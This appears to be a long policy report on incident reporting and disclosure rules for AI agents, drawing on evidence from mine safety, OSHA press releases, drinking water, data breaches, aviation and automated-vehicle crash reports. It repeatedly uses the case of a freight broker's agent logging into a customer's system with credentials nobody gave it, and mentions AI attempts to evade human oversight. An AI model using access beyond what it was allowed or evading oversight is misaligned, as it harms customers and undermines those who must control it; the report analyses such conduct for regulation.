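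A working reporting duty would have given the AI Office at least part of the answer to the question about the number of incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's scientific advisers warned of many incidents going unreported. OpenAI has since published incidents on its own initiative, under an internal framework that it announced in September to speed up disclosure. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) counted 19 published cases by the middle of that month. But the company chose which cases to publish and what to say about each.

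### Public incident registries

Researchers or volunteers compile public incident registries from press stories, security bulletins and voluntary submissions, and they can't demand an explanation from the firm involved. A legal reporting duty requires a particular firm to tell a particular authority about an incident by a deadline, but the public may never see the report. California, for example, exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law.

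CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "citizen reporting" for incident reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents this way. The best-known registry, the AI Incident Database, gathers public reports of harm from AI and groups those about the same event into one record.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Its reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory, so that records from different countries can be compared. The framework is a template and does not require any firm to report. The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents and hazards in news stories.

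Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, point out that general incident registries don't consistently record what the agent could do, how much freedom it had or whether a safeguard failed. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to produce 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and states whether the agent itself acted and whether anyone was harmed.

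An insurer can't use the registry to find out how often agents fail. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. These include 179 of the 202 attacks and safety failures that people observed in real use, but only five of the 285 weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or responsibly disclosed. If researchers had published twice as many of these weaknesses, with the same proportion of harm, the overall share would have fallen to 24% even if agents were no safer.

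Figures about autonomy are just as easy to misread. Among generative systems that acted by themselves, 54% of the records on fully autonomous ones involved harm, compared with 8% of the records on those that needed human approval. For an underwriter, this gap is weak evidence that removing approval makes an agent far more dangerous, though that may well be true. The approval group contained only two incidents from real use, and almost all its other records described weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

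An accident rate also needs a measure of exposure:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ amount of use.

The registry contains 87 harmful failures that involved no attacker, but no registry records how many tasks agents have carried out, so the failure rate is unknown. Eighty-seven failures would be alarming in 10,000 tasks and reassuring in 100 billion. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have the same problem. They also miss incidents that never reach the news, and the RubyGems case took about four months to reach it.

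A regulator could calculate an incident rate by combining incident reports with registration data. Suppose registered freight brokers told it that their agents sign five million contracts a year, and the same brokers had to report every unauthorised login. Fifty reports in a year would mean one for every 100,000 contracts. The rate would be too low if some brokers hid unauthorised logins or never looked for them.

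### Proposals for a wider duty

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators should examine events that are serious enough. Regulators should require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, specify what data developers must preserve, and pilot safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan repairs, regulators should check that they make them, and the lessons should reach the whole industry.

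Most of these respond to something that went wrong in 2026. Reporting rules that covered near misses and testing would have settled most of the argument over Hugging Face. Better attribution might have brought the RubyGems case to light sooner, since outsiders had to work out whose agents were involved. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that its limited scope left important questions open. The EU regime doesn't require outside investigations. None of the seven headings mentions telling the victim, and the failure to do that was the main problem in the Medicare case.

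Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Like the AI AGENT Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and voter surveys that Uuk cites suggest that concerns about AI contributed to the win. A similar bill may therefore have better prospects in the next Congress.

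Australia's government is also planning tighter rules (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). A reporting duty there would need to apply to foreign developers, because the company with the information was in California. It would also need to name an office that receives reports at any hour. OpenAI deserved criticism for using a public inbox, but companies should be told where to send such reports.

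### Objections to reporting more

A regulator that asks for near misses may receive more reports than it can read. Paper Notes' summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. It also cites hospital studies that found only about four harmless events for each harmful one: 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% a minor one and fewer than 1% a serious one.

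If agents caused 500 harmful events a year, the hospital ratio would produce about 2,000 near-miss reports and the higher estimate about 150,000. At half an hour per report, reading them would take one person about seven months in the first case and about 45 people a full year in the second. Neither ratio comes from data on AI agents, which can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices.

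A sensible rule would therefore count repeated failures with the same cause as one event. It could also require firms to report promptly only those near misses that might have caused serious harm, and to summarize the rest periodically. California already uses periodic summaries for a related purpose. By default, large developers must send its emergency office an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. However, firms would decide which near misses were potentially serious, and they have an interest in finding few.

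Reports can also expose security weaknesses. A useful report explains how the agent got in, and a criminal could use that explanation before the victim has fixed the flaw. Confidential filing reduces this risk, and California's law also requires limits on access to reports about internal use. But confidentiality keeps the information from insurers, counterparties and other deployers that run the same model. Regulators could publish the lessons, without the technical details, once the victim has repaired its system. Until then, they would hold reports of unrepaired weaknesses, which hackers would want to steal.

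The third objection is that firms will have to report the same event several times. A frontier developer whose agent causes serious harm in several places could have to report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, within 15 days in California, and "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office. Agent Liability EU, an online guide to the law, notes that reporting under the AI Act would not replace notification under the EU's data protection rules if personal data leaked. These reports usually need information from the same engineers who are trying to stop the damage.

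Overlapping reporting duties are a good argument for a common form, but a weaker one against reporting at all. Lawmakers have already written provisions to reduce the overlap. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of certain high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. California's law allows its emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead. Congress has not passed such a rule. The White House has issued a statement, but developers are still subject to several state regimes.

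### The broker's login under a near-miss rule

Even if a legislature adopted GovAI's first recommendation and required reports of near misses, the broker wouldn't have to report the login, because GovAI's proposals apply to developers of frontier models. The developer would have to report the login only if it found out, and the broker would have no duty to tell the developer. To cover this case, the law would need to require deployers such as the broker to report incidents themselves or inform the developer.

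If it applied to deployers, the broker would next have to decide whether the login "could have caused harm", which depends on what the credentials allowed. The broker might reasonably say no if the agent could only view shipping schedules, but the answer is clearly yes if it could have redirected $2 million worth of cargo. That is 1/500 of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a threshold meant for catastrophes would exclude nearly everything a freight broker's agent can do.

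The broker could also argue that harm was never likely, because the agent was only trying to book a truck. A rule based on what the agent did would leave less room for this argument. It might require a report whenever an agent accesses someone else's system without authorisation. The broker would then have to report the login whatever the agent was trying to do, and the rule could cover the visa applications by also requiring reports of false submissions. The rule would also catch some trivial events, such as an agent using a colleague's password to open a shared calendar at a partner firm, so it would probably need a simple exception for access that could not have changed or revealed anything important.

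The deadline also depends on whose knowledge counts as the broker's. Say the agent logged in on 3 March, an employee read the log on 20 March, and the head of operations heard about it on 2 April. A 72-hour deadline would expire on 23 March if the employee's knowledge counts, and on 5 April if only a manager's does. Counting the employee's knowledge would get incidents reported sooner, but it could discourage the broker from having anyone read the logs unless the law also required regular reviews.

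On California's reporting form, the broker would give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. If the incident involved an agent, the regulator would also want to know which credentials the agent used, where it found them, what they allowed it to do and whether the broker had revoked them. The customer needs this information even more than the regulator, because it may have to change its passwords and check what else the agent touched. None of the American state rules in the table would require anyone to tell the customer.

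## Does disclosure make firms safer?

If a law had required the freight broker to report its agent's stray login, the report would have protected people only if somebody had read it and acted differently as a result. Customers, investors or workers who learn of a failure through public disclosure may punish the firm, and other firms may then take more care. People can also learn from incident reports. An engineer at another broker that rents the same model could read how the agent found the credentials and move that broker's passwords where its own agent can't reach them.

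Disclosure can put pressure on firms or help them learn, but these aims call for different rules. To put pressure on a firm, disclosure must be public and carry some threat of loss, which gives the firm a reason to admit as little as possible. Firms give the candid detail needed for learning more readily when nobody will use it against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical American industries. It notes that few reporting systems pursue both aims and suggests that regulators may need a separate system for each.

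If disclosure works by putting pressure on firms, harm should fall at firms whose failures become public, compared with similar firms whose failures don't. It should fall most where the people who receive the disclosure have the most power over the firm. If disclosure works by helping firms learn, a particular kind of failure should become rarer once people know its cause, even at firms that never suffered it. A notice can also reduce harm without making the firm more careful. For example, a haulier that hears its bank details have leaked can change accounts before a thief uses them.

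A count of reports can't show any of this, because

reports = incidents × share of incidents that firms report.

Reported incidents can rise after a disclosure law even if agents become safer. Suppose brokers' agents make 1,000 unauthorised logins a year and the brokers report 5% of them, or 50. A new law raises the reported share to 60%, and the brokers also tighten their controls, which cuts unauthorised logins to 800. Reports then rise from 50 to 480. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, because firms may have stopped looking for incidents. A good study therefore uses a measure of harm that doesn't depend on how honestly firms obey the new rule.

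### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The US law that required listed mine operators to report safety violations in their securities filings revealed nothing new, because the mine-safety regulator already published the same records on its website. It is therefore a good test of whether the pressure of disclosure makes firms safer.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. It examined 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the mines covered by the disclosure law, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, by 0.9% according to Chicago Booth's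 account of the research, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

Investors seem to have noticed the filings. A company must file a Form 8-K when an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. For a listed freight broker worth $400 million, those 1.4 points would cost shareholders $5.6 million, probably far more than the company would spend to keep passwords away from an agent.

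The result may overstate how much disclosure improved safety. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, three months before Congress passed the law. The mine's owner was a listed company, so other listed owners may have become more careful even without the law. Mine operators also report their own injuries, and listed owners had a new reason to leave out minor ones. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

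Woody objects that the rule stretches the concept of materiality and misses every mine whose owner isn't registered with the SEC. A similar rule for agents would have the same gap. A listed broker could hire a private contractor to run its negotiating agent, and the contractor would have no filings in which to report the agent's failures.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but didn't disclose the cutoff outside the agency. Employers therefore couldn't aim to stay below it, and a site that owed $41,000 was probably much like one that owed $39,000.

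Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this administrative accident to study the effect of press releases on other workplaces. After a press release, sites in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations than they would have had otherwise, and fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The paper's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation. The 73% figure is the same in the draft and in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper.

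The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared what workers would do with the news. Johnson also considers whether press releases mainly remind managers that OSHA exists and might inspect them next. That is less likely, because managers in areas with weak unions would have read the same reminders, and their sites didn't improve. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways too, so this pattern is good evidence about the mechanism but not proof.

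Few of the people a broker's agent could harm have that kind of leverage. Hauliers are mostly small, scattered firms that compete with each other for loads. Publicity about an agent might worry a broker more if it reached two or three large customers, who could take their freight elsewhere.

OSHA also used its own inspectors to find violations and its own staff to write the press releases, so it didn't rely on employers to describe their failings. A broker that reports its own login can leave things out, as Cruise did when nobody from the company mentioned that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian.

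### Reports on drinking water

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, puts the reduction in severe health violations at 40% to 57%.

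*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the work to the whole country. The smallest water suppliers need only provide a report on request, those with more than 500 customers must publish it, and those with 10,000 or more must mail it. The researchers matched suppliers on either side of each threshold and compared how their violations changed. Health-related violations fell by about 33%, and the reduction lasted throughout the four years studied. Mailing the report or putting it online seemed to add little to the effect of publishing it.

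Baker and colleagues doubt that public pressure explains why water suppliers changed. Nearly every supplier is a local monopoly, so customers can't leave. The researchers estimate that even if every customer bought bottled water, a supplier would lose only about 3% of household demand. Suppliers also responded in much the same way whatever their customers' incomes and politics, which would be surprising if angry customers were driving the change. The researchers think it more likely that suppliers learned about their own weaknesses by measuring and reporting them, but they had no data on internal processes to test this.

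A rule could therefore make firms safer even if almost nobody read the disclosures. If the broker had to compile a yearly list of its agents and everything they had done without permission, somebody would have to ask the sales team what software it runs and read the logs where the login appears. Water suppliers also had to test their water, so they couldn't comply by staying ignorant of the results.

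Firms may also improve whatever they have to report and neglect the rest. A water supplier can kill more microbes by adding disinfectant, but disinfectants create by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for this trade-off and found no sign of it. Earlier research had found that some suppliers chose convenient times and places to take samples, and Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this. The official data are also incomplete. A federal audit estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health-related violations to the national database, but only 16% of violations of monitoring rules.

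### Data breaches and identity theft

Data breach notification laws resemble a duty to report agent incidents more closely than water reports do. They apply to ordinary businesses, concern failures of computer systems and often require a firm to reveal something that nobody else has noticed. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that didn't.

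*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data to estimate that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a fall in identity theft in the early years, but no significant change in identity theft, or in the number or size of breaches, over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. If identity theft fell for a while but breaches didn't, customers were probably protecting themselves better while firms were no more secure.

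Their count of breaches comes from a public list of known cases. Notification laws presumably made more breaches known, so the true number could have fallen even if the count did not change, as the formula above shows. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* makes a similar comparison between states but finds that firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Firms were also more likely to appoint executives with technical expertise and to repair weak controls. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and citing only one of them is misleading.

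Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured how new firms' web server software was instead of counting breaches, which can go unreported. Visitors can usually see which version of the software a company's server runs, and old versions have known security flaws. Records for 213,810 companies showed that California's breach disclosure law led firms with headquarters there to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. One estimate put the average change at about ten days. The most popular websites moved to software about a month newer.

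This is good evidence that firms responded, but only a little. The comparison may understate the effect, because the law also covered companies outside California that had customers there. Even if the true effect were twice as large, most firms would still have run fairly old software.

Customers may not punish breaches enough to worry firms. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain from which thieves stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used one large bank's data on debit card purchases at 302 stores. Of these, 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles, so their customers could easily go elsewhere. They found no sign that these stores lost sales relative to the other 114 in the weeks after the news broke.

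Hydari and colleagues' conclusion that disclosure laws may be ineffective is stronger than their data support. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the standard error was 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of roughly 16%. The data on store visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected both groups of stores equally. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer whose customers spent less through the breached sales channel, although the effect faded and some customers moved to the retailer's other channel.

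The details of a data breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) studied the parts of these laws separately and compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the change.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
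| The duty also covers encrypted data | About 10% lower |
| Firms must notify the people affected | 3–5% lower |
| People can sue | 3–5% lower |
| Firms must give notice even when they judge the risk low | About 5% higher |

These results favour telling a regulator about an agent's failures over sending a notice to everyone who might be connected to them. But Kesari counts reports of identity theft, not actual thefts. The last row may mean that people stop paying attention when they receive too many notices, or that a worrying letter prompts more people to file a report. In the second case, unnecessary notices do less harm than the table suggests.

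The figure for encrypted data shows how an exemption can weaken a law. Many states excused firms from giving notice if the lost data were encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites research showing that hospitals in these states encrypted more of their records, but identity theft reports fell further where states removed the exemption, perhaps because thieves sometimes steal the key as well. If a law on agents exempted any action that a person had approved, brokers might have a clerk approve several hundred actions a day with little review.

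Firms can also prepare to pay for a breach instead of preventing it. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, American companies held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws. Extra cash makes it easier for a broker to compensate a haulier, but it doesn't make the broker's agent less likely to misuse a password.

### Restaurant grades and unread notices

Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display letter grades in their windows since 1998, and for years this was the favourite example of successful disclosure. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. A grade is easy to read, and diners who see a C can choose another restaurant.

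Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and concluded that the finding that grading reduced hospital admissions does not hold up. A few years before the grades appeared, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. As the outbreak ended, admissions fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had changed nothing about their restaurants. Applying the original method to those counties produced the same "effect" of grading. Ho and colleagues add that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so a study covering a short period can easily find an effect where none exists.

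In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result. Admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but they accept that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that grading may have influenced neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, the critics' answer, extends the data back two years to include the outbreak's peak in 1994, and the effect disappears. The critics have the stronger case, but it doesn't prove grading useless, because they also found that sounder methods couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect in these data.

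Grades can also become less informative. Ho's earlier research, as described by the Transparency Policy Project (2015), found that inspectors in San Diego had become too generous with high grades and that inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. Most people do not do all three. Each new notice also leaves readers less time for the others. A haulier that books ten loads a week through brokers' AI agents would receive about 500 deployment notices a year and, at a minute each, would need more than eight hours to read them.

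This criticism is convincing about notices meant to help an individual make a choice. It applies less well to the mine and water rules, which seem to have changed what firms did without requiring ordinary people to study anything. Professional investors read the mine filings, and the water suppliers may have learned most from writing their own reports. A deployment notice to hauliers is the kind of disclosure that Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect to fail, but a report to an insurer or a regulator is more promising.

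### Near misses in aviation and hospitals

Danish air traffic controllers used to report very few near misses, because a report could lead to punishment and appear in the newspapers. In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that kept reports confidential and gave immunity from penalties to controllers and pilots who reported an incident within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover gross negligence or the abuse of alcohol or drugs, and anyone who failed to report an incident could be fined.

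Denmark's air traffic service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft flying too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The increase shows how much people had kept to themselves, since flying in Denmark had obviously not become 65 times as dangerous.

These numbers show that a duty to report near misses can work if the person who reports doesn't suffer for it. They don't show that flying became safer, because serious accidents are so rare in a country of Denmark's size that a meaningful change in the rate could take decades to detect. The immunity protected individuals, and a similar rule at the freight broker might protect the salesperson who admits to running an unapproved agent. That salesperson is probably the only one who can tell management about it.

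The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In a 2015 review of 43 studies, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after staff reported incidents, but little evidence that reporting improved patient outcomes or changed how managers thought about safety. They concluded that reporting would work better if there were clear criteria for what counts as an incident and if clinical teams ran it themselves instead of sending forms to a central department.

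A hospital that collects reports without acting on them adds paperwork but doesn't become safer. CSET observes that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, whereas transport has investigative boards that look for the root cause of an accident and recommend changes. If a regulator of AI agents received 150,000 near-miss reports and had nobody to investigate the important ones, the reports would probably add paperwork without making firms safer.

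Learning also improves when several people can report the same event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that reporting systems in American aviation capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. In the broker's case, the customer's logs could show what the agent opened, and the broker's logs could show why it tried to.

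Researchers disagree about how much of this reporting should be compulsory. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) proposes to start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. It warns that a broad or vague duty would produce a mass of poor reports or grudging compliance. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be compulsory. Denmark's example partly supports GovAI, but Danish controllers had a clear professional idea of what a near miss was. Until deployers of AI agents have one too, the narrower duty seems safer, provided it covers a few unmistakable events, such as an agent entering somebody else's system.

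### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest thing to incident reporting for autonomous agents may be the order that applied to Cruise. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It also covered driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Firms had one day to send the first report of a serious crash.

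The first year's figures show how hard such reports are to interpret. Manufacturers reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. Tesla had many of these cars on the road, and they sent crash data back to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The regulator warned against comparing manufacturers, because it didn't know how far each one's cars had driven with the system on. Similarly, a deployer that logs everything its agent does would look worse than one that logs nothing, because it would have more incidents to report.

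An amended order, in force from June 2025, extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also excused firms from reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles that caused less than $1,000 of property damage, and some driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a car needed towing. The changes save effort on trivial events, but reports should fall even if the cars are no safer. A researcher who compared 2024 with 2026 without adjusting for the changes would mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in the technology.

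The reports have led to some repairs. In May 2024 the regulator opened an investigation of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, partly because of crashes Waymo had reported under the order. Several of its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo updated its software and in 2025 formally recalled 1,212 vehicles over the fault. The same repair reached the entire fleet, an advantage automated systems have over human drivers.

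One repair doesn't show that the order reduced crashes overall. That would be hard to measure, because the order covered every manufacturer of such vehicles at once and left no obvious comparison group. Waymo also had strong reasons to stop its cars from driving into gates. The order probably helped the regulator find the pattern and insist on a remedy.

### Which agent disclosures could work

The more successful rules all required firms to disclose simple measures that already existed, such as mine citations, workplace penalties and breaches of water standards. Inspectors or compulsory tests produced much of the information, so firms could not easily improve their figures by describing themselves more favourably. There was also someone who could act on the information, such as an investor who could sell, a union that could make demands or a water engineer who could fix the plant. Bommasani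 and colleagues make a similar point about advanced AI when they recommend a "trust but verify" policy that combines disclosure with independent checks.

Disclosures about agents do poorly by these standards:

| Disclosure | Simple measure of safety? | Audience able to act? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to an insurer | Partly, such as signing limits and past incidents | Yes, through the price and terms | Usually only after a claim |
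| Risk factors for investors | Rarely | Yes, but they have little reason to if only outsiders lose | Mostly after a loss |
| Deployment notice to a haulier | No | Only if the haulier has other work | Rarely |
| Entry in a register | Possibly, such as the most an agent could commit before anyone noticed | Yes, if the regulator can suspend the agent | Only if the regulator inspects |
| Incident report | Not without a figure for use | Yes, if the regulator investigates and shares the lesson | Sometimes, from the victim's logs |

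Incident reports and register entries look most likely to make firms safer, especially if a regulator combines them to calculate an incident rate. Insurers have the power to act, but their record of making customers safer is mixed. The deployment notice is useful in other ways, for example so that a haulier knows whom to call, but there is little reason to expect it to make the agent more reliable.

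A simple measure of agents' behaviour would be easy to manipulate. Suppose the law made brokers publish the number of unauthorised logins by their agents per 100,000 tasks, and one broker's rate was ten. Its managers could reduce the rate to zero by giving the agent standing permission to enter every system it had been breaking into. The agent would behave as before but have more power to do damage. The law would need to make brokers disclose their agents' permissions as well as their violations, so that a regulator could see when a broker had permitted what used to be a violation.

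The outside check is the hardest part to provide. OSHA inspectors can see a missing guardrail, but an inspector at the broker's office would see only the logs the broker had kept, and an agent's behaviour could change the next day with a new model. Customers' logs offer a partial check because the broker doesn't control them. A regulator could also test a sample of registered agents by posing as a haulier and giving each one a chance to misuse a password.

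### Measuring the effect of an AI law

All this evidence comes from industries other than AI agents, except for the crash reports, which cover a special kind of agent. The research on New York's hiring law measured whether employers complied, and even perfect compliance wouldn't show that hiring had become fairer. California's reporting duty for frontier developers began in January 2026, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers that August. Both are too recent for a comparison like those for mines or water.

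Waiting may not be enough, because serious incidents may be too rare to reveal an improvement. Suppose the firms that a law covers would otherwise have 20 serious incidents a year, and the law prevents a fifth of them, leaving 16 on average. If the incidents are independent, the yearly count varies by chance by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so nobody could tell the improvement from a lucky year. With 2,000 incidents a year, the chance variation would be about 45, and a reduction of 400 would be obvious.

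Agent incidents may not be independent either. If hundreds of firms rent the same model, one faulty update could cause most of a year's incidents in a week. A law that took effect just after such an episode would seem very effective, as the restaurant grades did after the salmonella outbreak. Counting near misses would give researchers more events, but the law would change the share of them that firms report as well as the number that occur.

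Lawmakers could make a reporting duty easier to evaluate by applying it only above a cutoff, such as 250 employees. Researchers could then compare deployers slightly above the cutoff with those slightly below it. The customer cutoff for water suppliers' obligations and the OSHA penalty cutoff both gave researchers similar organisations to compare. Researchers would need harm data that is available for both groups regardless of the duty. Insurance claims might provide it where policies still cover agents, since a broker with 240 employees has as much reason to claim for a loss as one with 260.

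## Does disclosure shift liability?

A disclosure rule can change who pays for an agent's mistakes without making the agent any safer. A liability shift occurs when the disclosure itself, rather than a change in the likelihood of the loss, changes who bears it.

Suppose the freight broker's agent tells a haulier how cold to keep a load of frozen food. Each year there is a 2% chance that it gives the wrong temperature and $50,000 of food spoils. The haulier must compensate the food's owner and then claims the money back from the broker. The broker starts sending a notice that an AI agent writes the instructions and may get them wrong. Suppose a court would hold that a haulier who took the load after this warning should bear 60% of the loss.

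| | Chance of loss | Broker's expected cost | Haulier's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 2% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Notice | 2% | $400 | $600 | $1,000 |

The notice saves the broker $600 a year, but just as much food spoils. A haulier that understood this would charge the broker $600 more, which would undo the shift. A haulier that didn't read its notices, or couldn't afford to turn down loads, would bear the cost itself.

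A shift can still improve safety if it moves the loss to the party that can prevent it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose the broker could catch 90% of the wrong temperatures with an automatic check that costs $1,200 a year, and the haulier could catch 80% by phoning the food's owner, which would cost $100 a year. Without the notice, nobody acts, because the check costs the broker more than it saves and the haulier bears none of the loss. With the notice, the haulier phones, because spending $100 saves it $480, and the total expected loss falls from $1,000 to $200.

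The same notice can also cause harm. Suppose the check costs only $500 and the haulier has nobody to phone. Without the notice, the broker buys the check because it saves $900. With the notice, the check would save the broker only $360, so the broker doesn't buy it, and the expected loss rises from $100 to $1,000.

Disclosure can change who bears a loss in four ways. A warning can weaken the recipient's claim, a safe harbour can protect a firm that reports, a firm that stays silent can lose its insurance or its defence, and a report can become evidence against the firm that wrote it.

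### Warnings

American product law requires sellers to warn of foreseeable dangers that users wouldn't otherwise know about. A seller that gave an adequate warning can defeat a claim that it failed to warn. In most states a user who ignored the warning may also recover less, because courts reduce damages for the user's own carelessness.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so instead of warning about it. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against this, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available. Similarly, a developer that could easily stop its agent from using credentials nobody gave it would struggle to defend itself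 by having warned that the agent might misuse credentials.

This rule would help few hauliers, because product law mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, which gives a firm more freedom to limit its liability by giving notice. But under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can limit liability for other negligent losses only as far as is reasonable. Under the Act, knowing about such a notice does not by itself mean accepting the risk. A notice also cannot normally weaken the claim of someone who never received it, such as the customer whose system the broker's agent entered.

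A disclosure may do little to protect a firm if the firm's own software contradicts it. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that passengers could not claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

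A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The correct rule was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt's claim depended on his having reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada would have had a better argument if the chatbot had carried a clear label saying its answers might be wrong. The freight broker could put such a label on its agent's instructions, but hauliers would then have to confirm every temperature with a person, and the broker would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

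### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

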